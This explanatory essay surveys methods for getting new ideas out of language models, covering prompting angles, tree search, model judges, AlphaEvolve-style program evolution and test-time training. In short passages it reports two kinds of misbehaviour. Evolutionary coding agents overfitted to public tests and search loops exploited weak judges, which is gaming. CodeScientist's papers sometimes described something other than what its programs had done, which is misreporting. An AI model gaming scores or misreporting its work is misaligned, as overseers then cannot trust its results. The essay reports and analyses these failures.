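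Goedecke tried to build such a loop and had trouble with the first step. When he asked a model for a concrete fact, he kept getting the same few, and he couldn't find a prompt that reliably produced a random one. This is mode collapse in the step that was supposed to supply variety. He ended up asking Claude Opus for twenty facts about one discipline after another and pasting the lists into a file. Naming a different discipline each time varied the facts, and an ordinary program could then pick facts from the file at random.

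The second step also went badly. He tried o3, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and all of them tended toward vague connections. Given touch screens and mycelium, the threadlike network of a fungus, a model might propose touch screens that use mycelium's networked nature, without describing a workable design.

It seemed to help when Goedecke limited the store to mechanisms, meaning descriptions of how something works, and gave the script a specific problem. A mechanism has parts and effects that a model can transfer to another problem, while "networked nature" could describe almost anything. With random topics, he often couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones, but the valuable ideas became obvious when he chose a problem he knew well.

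He also tried filling the context with poetry, prose and stray facts, hoping they would influence the answers the way half-formed thoughts influence a person. The models answered as if the extra text weren't there. He suspected that training them as assistants had taught them to ignore anything that looked irrelevant, but he acknowledged that his prompts might have been the problem. If he is right, a script has to make an angle part of the task, because unrelated text added to the prompt may have no effect.

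The finished prototype produced a few ideas that were new to Goedecke and looked promising, and he thought he would pay for a tool about 30% better. This is one programmer's impression of his own project, using models from 2025. He didn't count the failures or compare the output with that of a plain request. His changes did move the loop from pure chance towards a search for methods that fit a given problem.

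### Choosing the approach before the details

*Unleashing the Creative Mind*, a 2023 paper by Ling, Fang and colleagues, had already tried this kind of search in mathematics. The paper found that when GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 got a hard problem wrong, its repeated attempts often relied mainly on one tactic. One example asks how many whole-number values of a give the equation x² + ax + 5a = 0 whole-number solutions. GPT-4 started from the quadratic formula, which gives whole-number solutions only if a² − 20a is a perfect square, and went wrong.

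Another approach gives the answer in a few lines. If the two solutions are m and n, then m + n = −a and mn = 5a, so mn + 5(m + n) = 0. Adding 25 to both sides gives (m + 5)(n + 5) = 25. Only a few pairs of whole numbers multiply to 25, and they give four values of a, which are −16, 0, 20 and 36.

Ling and colleagues' script first asks GPT-4 for up to four relevant techniques. It then has a model write 16 solutions with each technique in the prompt. This changes how often the model uses each technique. Suppose the factoring trick appears in 2% of plain attempts and works 80% of the time, while the usual method never works. A plain attempt succeeds 1.6% of the time. If the script lists both techniques and uses them equally often, the rate rises to 40%.

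The real gains were much smaller. On 140 of the hardest problems in the MATH competition dataset, a majority vote over 64 plain GPT-4 attempts got 40.9% right, and the technique script got 44.3%. With GPT-3.5 writing the solutions, accuracy rose from 22.1% to 25.0%, and on a larger set of 1,047 problems it rose from 32.2% to 35.2%.

The technique script also chose its final answer differently. It took a vote within each group of 16 solutions, picked at random one solution with the winning answer, and had GPT-4 compare the picks from the different groups. When the researchers used a simple vote for both methods with GPT-3.5, the techniques brought no gain, scoring 21.8% against 22.1% without them. When GPT-4 was the judge for both, the techniques led by 25.0% to 22.9%, a difference of three problems out of 140. A good but unusual technique can fill one group with correct solutions and still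 lose a vote across all groups, so the benefit of new angles depends on how the script judges the results.

GPT-4 rated 94% of the suggested techniques as relevant, but the model that wrote the solutions sometimes did not use them or applied them incorrectly. GPT-3.5 failed to use them more often than GPT-4 did.

### A fixed list with a trained selector

Ling and colleagues had a model suggest new techniques for every problem. Lagzian, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *MIRAGE*, instead used a fixed list of 20 perspectives, including algebra, geometry, probability, graphs, game theory and physics. They trained a small model, the selector, to predict which perspectives would help with a given question. For each of 5,700 exam questions, the selector chose a set of perspectives, a second model answered from each of them, and a majority vote decided the answer. The selector's reward was

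r = 1 − 0.05 × k/20 for a correct answer, and −0.05 × k/20 for a wrong one

where k is the number of perspectives chosen. A correct answer from all 20 therefore earns 0.95, and one from eight earns 0.98. This small penalty was enough to bring the selector down to about eight perspectives per question.

On questions held back from training, the selector's choices gave 74.0% accuracy, close to the 74.5% from using all 20 perspectives. Eight perspectives picked at random gave 63.1%. The selector and the random picks used almost the same number of calls, so the 11-point difference suggests that the angles changed the answers and that a script should match the angles to the problem.

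In the main experiments, the script tries the highest-ranked perspective first and asks the model how confident it is. If the confidence is high enough, the script stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next perspective, with the previous answer in the context, and combines the answers if none of them reaches the threshold. The researchers compared this with a plain chain of thought and with DIPPER, an earlier method that asks each question with several general instructions, such as to use analogies or to consider the opposite. The results for two of their five models show where the script helped:

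| Test | Model | Chain of thought | DIPPER, 5 prompts | MIRAGE | Perspectives used on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.8% | 88.5% | 95.5% | 1.02 |
| | GPT-4o | 90.7% | 81.8% | 92.0% | 1.10 |
| Competition problems (MATH500) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.6% | 80.2% | 84.4% | 1.45 |
| | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 75.6% | 70.6% | 1.30 |
| Science and maths exams (MMLU-Pro) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.8% | 55.2% | 83.8% | 2.14 |
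| | GPT-4o | 37.3% | 36.3% | 61.0% | 3.58 |
| Game of 24 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.4% | 97.6% | 99.2% | 1.13 |
| | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 85.6% | 76.4% | 1.01 |

The last column shows that Gemini used 1.02 perspectives on average on the school problems, so at most about 2% of the questions got a second one. Most of the small gain on those problems therefore can't come from combining angles. It may come from choosing a good first angle or from the form of the prompt. MIRAGE's prompt asks for the answer on a separate line, while the DIPPER prompts don't specify a format. Five DIPPER prompts did worse than one chain of thought on the school problems for both models, which suggests that the DIPPER baseline had problems unrelated to reasoning. Lagzian and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

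In Game of 24, the stopping rule often ended the search too early because GPT-4o was confident in its wrong answers. The model got almost a quarter of the puzzles wrong, but the script tried a second perspective on at most about 1% of them. A few lines of code can check whether an equation makes 24, and with that check the script could have continued until it found a correct one.

A test with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B gives better evidence that combining angles helps. On the school problems, the best single perspective scored 74.1% and a plain chain of thought scored 79.8%, but all 20 perspectives together scored 88.4%. The perspectives apparently led to different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. However, 20 plain chains of thought would also differ from one another, and the paper doesn't report a score for a vote among them.

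Many angles on the list change little besides the wording. The paper has GPT-4o prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n² from all 20 perspectives. The geometric proof builds a square layer by layer, with each layer adding the next odd number, which explains why the sum is a square. The logical one is a standard proof by induction. In the game theory version, players take turns adding odd numbers and the "game sum equilibrium is n²". In the machine learning version, a model trained on examples learns that the sum is n². The last two answers assume the result and restate it in another field's vocabulary, so counting them as independent confirmations would greatly overstate the evidence for it.

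### Branching before the answer is complete

The methods so far set the angle before the model starts to write, but a script can also change direction partway through a solution. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divided Game of 24 into three steps of one equation each. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the steps might be 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. At each step, GPT-4 proposed several next equations in one call and rated whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24. The script kept only the five best partial solutions.

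On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% with a plain chain of thought and 74% with the tree. A vote over 100 chains solved only 9%, although at least one of the 100 was correct for 49% of the puzzles. About 60% of the plain chains had already failed after the first equation, because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24. The tree still solved 45% when it kept only the best partial solution at each step. Much of the gain therefore came from comparing possible steps before committing to one.

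Game of 24 suits this method unusually well because its steps are short and a model can often recognise a dead end. When Ling and colleagues tried the tree with GPT-3.5 on their competition problems, it got 13.5% right, compared with 22.1% for the vote over plain attempts. The comparison was uneven, with about eight solutions per problem for the tree and 64 for the vote. The tree is also much less necessary with newer models. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 90% of its Game of 24 puzzles with a plain chain of thought, although this was a different selection of puzzles.

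Fang and colleagues also use a tree, but to find different solutions instead of just one. Their script has to detect which unfinished solutions are heading towards the same answer, which is hard to tell from the text. They had Qwen3-8B write 512 solutions for each puzzle and compared pairs of them. Two solutions to the same puzzle looked very similar on standard text measures even when their answers were different. When they compared the full text, a pair with the same answer scored as more similar than a pair with different answers only 57% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. When they compared the network's internal activity while it wrote the final answer, the figure was 92%.

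The answer doesn't exist yet when a solution is unfinished, so the script makes the model guess. It appends words such as "The final answer is" to the partial solution and records the answer that follows. This is answer probing. The script then scores each partial solution by

V = 0.3 × (confidence in the probed answer) − 0.7 × (highest similarity to any partial solution already chosen)

and keeps the one with the highest score, repeating this until it has 16. Suppose one candidate has a confidence of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.9 to something already chosen, and another has 0.90 and 0.5. The first scores −0.345 and the second −0.08, so the script keeps the second, even though the model is less sure of it.

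Answer probing raised the share of Game of 24 solutions covered by 16 answers from 62% with ordinary sampling to 69%, for both Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy fell by one point for the first model and two for the second. GuidedSampling, a 2026 method that lists concepts first and then writes answers from them, reached only 64% with each model. Generating more ordinary answers gave most of the same improvement as probing. With Qwen3-8B, 29 ordinary answers, which used as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as 16 probed ones, covered 67.8% of solutions, compared with 69.1% for probing. Probing has a larger advantage when testing each candidate takes a lot of time or money, because there are 16 to check instead of 29.

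The method did less for open-ended ideas. On a benchmark that asks for scientific ideas from a keyword, model judges rated the variety of Qwen3-8B's ideas at 4.19 out of 10 with probing and 4.00 without it, and quality stayed about the same. The original version also needs access to the network's internal activity, which companies don't usually provide for their strongest models. A version that uses only text raised o3-mini's coverage in Game of 24 from 68% to 72%.

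Branching doesn't help when every branch reaches the same solution. The numbers 2, 2, 4 and 6 have five kinds of solution, including (4 + 2) × (6 − 2), but all 16 answers from Qwen3-8B were 6 × 4 + 2 − 2. Fang and colleagues found that no setting of the score led the model away from this trick, because the score can only be used to choose among partial solutions the model has already written. The script would then have to change the question, for example by ruling out the trick or asking for a product of two sums.

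## How candidate ideas are judged and built on

In Game of 24, a few lines of code can test every candidate a script produces. The day-dreaming loop has to rate open-ended ideas, so it uses a second prompt that asks a model to judge them. Gwern justifies this with the "generator-verifier gap", the premise that recognising a good idea is easier than having one. His example is a pun, which is easier to laugh at than to make.

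### Where checking is easier than finding

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 may take many divisions, because the smaller one is 89. Confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but once somebody has written it in a formal language, a computer can check every step against fixed rules. The computer checks only the formal version, so if the translation from ordinary mathematics contains a mistake, it may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Running a program also gives a quick and reliable result, but only for the inputs tested.

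Research ideas, by contrast, can be harder to check than to produce. A model can suggest in seconds that magnesium prevents migraines, but doctors need a trial with many patients to find out whether it does. Explanations are hard to judge because several can fit the same facts, and readers can mistake a fluent one for a correct one. Demski had this problem with proofs in ordinary language, whose flaws became harder to spot as the models improved.

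METR observes that when a field can measure progress with a single number, solutions to its problems are usually easy to check. Physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge one another's work on qualitative grounds, so a script in those fields can rarely use an exact checker.

### A few good ideas among many bad ones

Suppose a script produces a million candidates, of which 100 are good. A critic passes 90% of the good ones and only 1% of the bad ones. The numbers that get through are

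good: 0.90 × 100 = 90

bad: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Only 90 of the 10,089 survivors are good, which is less than 1%. The critic judges 99% of the candidates correctly, but so many candidates are bad that the bad ones it passes far outnumber the good ones. An exact checker that also missed ten good ideas but never passed a bad one would leave just the 90.

The ratio between the two pass rates determines how much a critic helps:

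odds after judging = odds before judging × (pass rate of good ideas / pass rate of bad ideas)

Here the ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, which improves the odds from 9,999 to 1 against to about 111 to 1 against. A second critic with the same pass rates and independent errors would leave 81 good ideas and about 100 bad ones. A third would leave about 73 good ideas and one bad one. But asking the same model three times doesn't provide three independent critics. A bad idea that passes once will probably pass again, and if the errors are identical, the second and third rounds remove nothing.

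Gwern gives a rough upper bound of 20 to 1 for the cost of background search, and suggests that a good solution might cost about a hundred times as much per task as an ordinary call. This excludes people's time. If a specialist spent ten minutes on each of the 10,089 surviving ideas, reading them would take about 1,680 hours, or almost 19 hours for each good idea.

### How well model judges recognise creative work

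Real model judges can be much worse than the critic in this example. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested several and reported the results of the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To test how well it judged research ideas, they used 513 accepted and 513 rejected submissions to a machine learning conference. They grouped papers with similar scores for soundness and presentation, so that the remaining difference would mostly reflect the ideas.

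A paper passed if the judge gave it at least 3 out of 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution. The judge passed 218 (42%) of the accepted papers and 180 (35%) of the rejected ones, a ratio of only 1.2 between the two rates. A judge with these pass rates would raise the share of good ideas in the example from one in 10,000 to about one in 8,300.

For stories, the researchers compared 150 plots by people with 150 by language models, and counted the human ones as creative. The judge passed three of the human plots and none of the models'. A judge that never passes bad candidates could be useful even if it misses most good ones, but a test of this size can't show that a judge is strict enough for a large search. A judge that passes 2% of bad candidates would still have about a 5% chance of passing none in a sample of 150, and it would pass about 20,000 out of a million bad candidates.

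Some of the judge's apparent errors may come from the labels, because a conference can reject a creative paper and a person can write a dull story. When annotators compared pairs of examples, they agreed with the labels only 73% of the time. But poor labels can't explain why the judge's verdicts on the same example were consistent across three runs only 40% of the time. In a test with practical problems, about 20% of the verdicts contradicted each other when the researchers asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional".

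Lu and colleagues also compared the judge's ratings of papers' contributions with those of human reviewers. The correlation was 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The highest correlation for any model was 0.23, for GPT-4o. Newer models may judge better. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a more specific weakness. Compared with expert reviews, model-written reviews put too much weight on technical validity and too little on novelty. This matters for a script that looks for new ideas, because its judge needs to be good at assessing novelty.

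If one judgement is unreliable, a script could also use several angles for judging. *Enhancing Self-Correction in Large Language Models through Multi-Perspective Reflection* (Costa, Soarez and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method. The model writes a first answer, then criticises it in four separate calls, one each for logical errors, missing information, bias and neglected alternatives. A final call uses the criticisms to revise the answer. The paper reports large improvements, but its introduction calls the experimental results "fabricated yet plausible", so they are not evidence that the method works. The four criticisms also come from the same model, so they may all miss the same problems.

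### Ideas before and after the experiments

Human experts have trouble judging ideas too. In an earlier study, Si and colleagues asked researchers and a language model system to propose new ways to prompt language models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system retrieved published papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which ideas came from the system, rated its ideas more novel than the human ones.

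Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people carry out 43 of the ideas. They randomly assigned each participating researcher an idea from a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, out of 10, changed as follows:

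| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures, which shows that the reviewers had overrated the model's ideas relative to the human ones. The model's ideas also ended up with lower average scores, but with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that they were worse.

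Si and colleagues checked whether the researchers who carried out the ideas had spoiled them by changing them. Six of the model's proposals included a study with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One reviewer had praised such a study as a possible major contribution, and a later reviewer criticised its absence. But even without those six proposals, the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

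A better explanation is that the first reviewers had to guess the results. Several wrote that an idea would make a good paper if the experiments succeeded. The later reviewers could see, for example, that a proposal called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the first reviewers had rarely mentioned. Scores from before and after the experiments were mostly weakly correlated, and for the excitement scores of the model's ideas, the correlation was negative.

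The tournament may have made this worse. A ranker that picks a few ideas out of thousands will pick some that look better than they are. If human reviewers like the same features the ranker favors, those ideas will score well as proposals and then disappoint when tried. The study didn't test this explanation. Its ideas were also all about prompting, so results might differ in other fields.

Experiments are a better way to judge ideas than opinions, but running them takes a long time. At 103 hours each, testing the 10,089 surviving ideas from the earlier example would take about a million hours.

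*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) had a model run the experiments as well. To generate ideas, the system put summaries of code it could use into a prompt with two randomly chosen papers, much as Gwern's loop pairs concepts. A person picked the interesting ideas and commented on them. The system then tried each of 50 ideas five times, at an average cost of $4.23 per attempt, or about $1,060 in total.

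The system built by Jansen and colleagues reported 19 discoveries. Outside reviewers read its papers, and Jansen and colleagues checked the code and tried to replicate the results. Six discoveries were judged at least minimally sound and new in a small way. Checking the code was important because the papers sometimes described something quite different from what the programs had done, which a judge reading only the papers could have missed. Human comments seem to have mattered too, since the number of accepted discoveries fell by about a third without them.

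### Programs that evolve

When an exact score is available, a script can use it to decide which ideas to accept and which to develop further. Google DeepMind (2025) dates its first success with this approach to 2023, when its system FunSearch used a language model to write short functions that helped solve an open problem. FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve entire files of hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

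*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a database of programs and their scores. For example, the problem might be to place 26 circles in a square, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The user supplies a simple program that places the circles and an evaluator, a second program that checks for overlaps and adds up the radii. At first, the database holds only the program that places the circles.

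In each round, the script draws a parent program from the database to improve and a few other programs as inspiration. It puts their code and scores into a prompt. The prompt can also include equations, scientific papers, randomly varied wording, or instructions that a model suggested in an earlier call. The script evolves these instructions in a separate database, so it can search for useful angles as well as useful programs.

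A model then writes a change to the parent, for example a new starting arrangement for the circles. Novikov and colleagues used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash for most suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The script applies the change, runs the new program, called the child, and scores the result. Some evaluations take 100 hours of computing, so the script can start with easy tests and continue only if the child does well on them. Promising children go into the database, where they can become parents.

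Selection can't depend on the score alone. A program that places the circles in rings may start out worse than a well-tuned grid but have more room to improve, and a strict ranking would delete it. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve balances the score against variety in properties such as program length and complexity. One technique, MAP-Elites, groups programs by these properties and keeps the best program in each group. Another divides the population into "islands" that evolve mostly on their own. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), some programs are deleted when the database is full.

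AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns the multiplication of two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method uses 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 matrices, and applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a method using 48 for complex numbers. The saving grows for larger matrices, because they can be split repeatedly into 4 × 4 arrangements. Matrices with 1,024 rows and columns need five levels of splitting, so the new method uses 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer.

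Later work extended the 48-multiplication method to real numbers, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). When two N-by-N matrices are multiplied by repeatedly splitting them into blocks, the number of operations grows roughly as N^2.792 with this method, compared with N^2.807 with Strassen's. But METR records that mathematicians had already lowered the best proven exponent to about 2.3713 by 2024, with a human proof at every step. On other problems, open systems soon caught up with AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

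Even when solutions can be scored exactly, people have a lot of work to do in setting the constraints and scoring rules. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months working out which ones would lead it to valid solutions. For example, if someone forgets to forbid overlapping circles, they will get a useless arrangement that scores very high.

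### What changes from one program to the next

You can't tell from a better final score whether the search found a new idea or adjusted an old one. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each, from four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. A model judge sorted every edit into one or more of nine types. In a sample of 200 edits, its labels exactly matched a person's 74.5% of the time. Model judges did much worse on creativity, probably because it is easier to say what an edit does than whether it is original.

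The most common edits adjusted numbers in the program, such as the size of a step, but edits that changed the program's structure were more likely to raise the score. In one structural edit, the model replaced a 14-sided arrangement of points with two seven-sided ones, one inside the other. Progress usually came in a few jumps. In the mathematical problems, the best program was typically only six edits away from the starting one, and most of the 100 rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to it.

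About 30% of the lines that models added were identical to lines that an earlier edit had deleted. This happened throughout nearly every run, which suggests that the models often repeated old attempts, although restoring a line can be sensible if deleting it was a mistake. A database of good programs doesn't by itself record what has already failed, so the fifth line of the loop, which stores the reasons for failure, could save many calls.

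Some of the higher scores came from exploiting the test. In programming contests, the systems could see a public score, but the organisers ranked programs using hidden test cases. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems scored, meaning that they adapted their programs to the public tests in ways that failed on the hidden ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606. The evaluator measured what it was supposed to in both cases, but the public score was a poor guide to the real goal.

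### Building on a discovery with fixed weights

Gwern's more basic objection to any such script is that a model whose weights never change can't learn from what it discovers. He compares it to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories, and he knows of no such person who has produced a major new idea. On his view, a model can't get far from what it already knows, because each call starts with the same knowledge.

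AlphaEvolve is a partial answer. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve uses models without training them on the target problem. Its script puts the best earlier programs into the context, and the model improves them. A long chain of small improvements can lead to a program the model would be very unlikely to write in one call.

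Notes have limits that memory in the weights does not. The script must choose which notes to include, and it may leave out the one the model needs. Notes also record conclusions better than skills. A mathematician who has worked on a problem for a year can often tell at a glance that an approach will fail, but may not be able to write down how they know. GPT-3.5, for example, could often identify the unnamed cities in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment after training, but not from examples in its context.

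Gwern's second reply is based on a growth model by the economist Charles Jones. In this model, people find the easiest ideas first, yet innovation can stay constant or even speed up, because each new idea can combine with all the old ones.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the value of each combination is an independent random number drawn from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so large values are rare. The best of N combinations then has an expected value of about ln N + 0.58. If the store contains 20 ideas and the loop can join only two of them, there are 190 combinations and the best is worth about 5.8. Doubling the store to 40 ideas gives 780 pairs but raises the best value only to 7.2. If the loop can combine any number of ideas, 20 ideas allow about a million combinations, the best worth 14.4, and 40 ideas allow about a trillion, the best worth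 28.3. Each additional combination raises the expected best value by less, but the number of combinations grows fast enough to compensate. Gwern's loop reaches these larger combinations by saving good pairs as new concepts.

The calculation assumes that somebody can find the best of a trillion combinations. A loop that can test only a million of them gets a value of about 14.4, whatever the size of its store. Real combinations are also related, so they aren't independent draws.

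A weak judge also lets plausible mistakes fill the store, and later calls build on them. If the script saved all 10,089 survivors from the earlier example, a random pair of saved ideas would both be good only about once in 12,700 draws. A loop that looks for ideas with high scores will also find ideas that exploit the judge's weaknesses, as the programs did with the public contest tests. Gwern calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and asks whether an outside authority should review results before the loop saves them.

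### Training during the search

A third response is to change the model's weights. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul et al., January 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which trains a model on the problem it is trying to solve. In this kind of training, the model writes a batch of candidates, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. The changed model then writes the next batch. Because the improvement is now in the weights, it no longer depends on what the script puts into the context.

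METR reports that Yuksekgonul and colleagues claimed advances on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing power. METR expected methods like this to speed up progress in optimisation and was puzzled to find no clear acceleration across seven public series of records. Companies may be keeping their improvements secret, or the method may suit some problems much better than others.

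*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) reports experiments on four TTT-Discover problems with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each run had six rounds of 64 attempts and took about 32 hours on one graphics processor. On the problem with 26 circles, the best result matched the one published for TTT-Discover. The method trains five variants of the model together and tries to keep them different, because training on successful attempts can reduce variety, as Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's analysis predicts.

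These problems all have a score that can rise gradually, so every valid arrangement of circles gives the training algorithm something to learn from, even if it is far from the record. A proof graded only as right or wrong provides much less information. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a proof on each attempt, 384 attempts would include a success less than 4% of the time, and otherwise the algorithm would have nothing to reinforce. Training on the scores of a model judge would avoid this problem, but it would also teach the model to produce whatever the judge mistakenly rewards.

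Training during the search goes beyond the original proposal, which was to ask a model better questions about what it already knows. Because the weights that hold this knowledge change after every round, a success would show that the model can learn from an evaluator, but not that the solution's ingredients were already in the original weights. The distinction is not completely sharp, since AlphaEvolve leaves the weights unchanged but still gives the model new information through the scores in its prompts. A script that uses only a model judge is closest to the original proposal, but it has the least reliable way to tell whether its ideas are good.

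## How much the script adds to the model

A script that doesn't change a model's weights gets almost all its ideas from the model. In 2024, people on the forum LessWrong argued about how much this limits the script. The argument took place under a post in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, where Gillen had written that an AI system able to do research would have to pursue goals. The discussion turned to the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's script in which a language model proposes machine learning ideas, tests them and writes papers. A commenter called dxu was unimpressed by the papers and didn't expect a better script to help much.

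### The objection

In dxu's view, each model has a "base distribution", the range of quality in the answers it gives. Asking again sometimes produces a better answer from the same range, and a scaffold is a more elaborate way of asking again. A script that has the model check its own work stops some early mistakes from spoiling everything that follows. This removes many of the worst answers, but the best ones still have to come from the model.

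Generating more answers also brings diminishing gains. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and somebody can always pick out the best answer. On average, the best of 100 answers is then 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above, and the best of a million is 4.9 above. If a real discovery is ten standard deviations above the mean, nobody can afford enough calls to reach it.

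dxu concluded that scaffolding can't draw out abilities that were not "already present (in some strong sense)" in the model. If a model is far below people at scientific research, a script can close the gap only with an unreasonable amount of computing, and dxu meant unreasonable by the standards of a complexity theorist, someone who studies how the cost of a computation grows with the size of the problem.

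The objection is most specific about forming hypotheses, which includes picking the promising ones and designing a good experiment, and about interpreting the results. Both depend on a researcher's taste, and published papers rarely describe how the author did either. dxu thought a script could draw out these insights only if the model already had them within reach.

A script can make a model look more capable by putting other people's work in its context. dxu gives the extreme example of a prompt that contains a complete solution to the AI alignment problem (how to make AI systems do what people intend), followed by a request for one. The model would answer well, but somebody else would have done nearly all the thinking.

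### The reply

The reply's first argument was that written reasoning increases what a model can compute, so a script that makes a model write out its steps does more than resample. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea probably wrote the reply, because *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research* (sevdeawesome, 2024) quotes a commenter named Bogdan who had already made the same point about chains of thought.

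*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* proves that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can solve more kinds of problems when they write intermediate steps before answering. How much this helps depends heavily on the number of steps. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before each piece of output, which limits how many operations it can carry out one after another. Working out from a list of roads whether a driver can get from one town to another, for example, takes many consecutive steps if the route is long. Earlier researchers had proved that standard transformers can't solve some problems of this kind if they must answer immediately. If the model can write down the towns it has reached, each note becomes input for the next step.

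The proof shows what a transformer could do with suitable weights. It doesn't show that training finds those weights, or that a model able to trace a route can also form a good hypothesis.

dxu accepted the point about computing power and counted chains of thought as an improvement to the base distribution. But the AI Scientist already used them and its papers were still poor, so dxu called the improvement a one-time trick. Developers have since got a lot more out of this trick by training models to write much longer chains, which fits the paper's result that the number of steps matters. Even in the thread, one commenter pointed to OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, as significant evidence that models might soon surpass people in mathematics and coding.

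Cirstea's second argument rested on his view that almost all research improves on existing work or combines known ideas, often in ways that look obvious afterwards. More innovative research usually does the same with more distant fields or at a higher level of abstraction. A model can search far more literature than a person can, consider more of it at once and make many attempts with little effort. Cirstea thought this could make up for weaker research taste where tests are quick and reasonably reliable. He admitted that his own research, which draws heavily on existing work, might bias him.

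The two sides disagree partly about how common each grade of novelty is. If most discoveries are new combinations, a script that brings the right ideas together could achieve a lot with a model with no special gift for insight. Cirstea found Claude 3.5 decent, though somewhat vague, at combining ideas from two or three papers when all of them were in its context. This gives little evidence about how well it combines ideas from stored knowledge.

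The AI Scientist didn't settle the question. Cirstea thought its papers were sometimes close to the standard of a workshop, a small specialist meeting that is easier to get into than a main conference. Another commenter, who had spent about a month trying to get intellectual work out of AI systems, said papers of that quality would be useless. In *All of Bogdan Ionut Cirstea's Comments + Replies*, Cirstea later linked to Sakana's announcement of an automatically written paper that had gone through human peer review for a workshop. Someone responding there called it "very low-quality".

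### A solution in six steps

Suppose a solution needs six steps, and the model has a 0.1 chance of finding each one. A complete attempt then succeeds with probability 0.1⁶, or once in a million, so a script that only repeats complete attempts would have to generate about six million steps for each success.

If an exact checker can test each step before the model goes on to the next, the same model needs ten tries per step on average, so the script finishes all six steps after about 60 tries. With n steps, the work falls from about 10ⁿ attempts at the whole solution to about 10n tries at single steps, a difference that matters in complexity theory. A script can therefore quickly find a solution that almost never appears in the model's own answers. dxu described scaffolding as a form of error correction, but the comparison with picking the best of many answers greatly understates what error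 correction can do when the checks are good.

The saving depends on how accurately the script checks each step. Every script in the table checks its finished solutions exactly, and only the check after each step differs. The weak judge passes 42% of right steps and 35% of wrong ones. These are the rates at which the model judge in Lu and colleagues' test passed accepted and rejected papers, respectively.

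| Check after each step | Right steps passed | Wrong steps passed | Finished solutions that are right | Steps generated per right solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Weak judge | 42% | 35% | 1 in 377,000 | 6,300,000 |
| Good critic | 100% | 5% | 1 in 9 | 385 |
| Exact checker | 100% | 0% | all | 60 |

A critic that accepts one in twenty wrong steps still provides almost all of the benefit. The weak judge doesn't help, because it rejects so many correct steps that the script has to generate slightly more steps than it would without a judge.

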